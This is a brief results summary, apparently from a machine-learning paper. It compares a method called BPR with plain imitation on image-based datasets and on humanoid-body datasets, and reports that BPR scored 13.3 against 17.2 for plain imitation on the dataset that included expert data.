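BPR had the highest score on three of nine datasets with camera images. Plain imitation did best on all three datasets with a humanoid body, scoring 17.2 against BPR's 13.3 on the one that included expert data.
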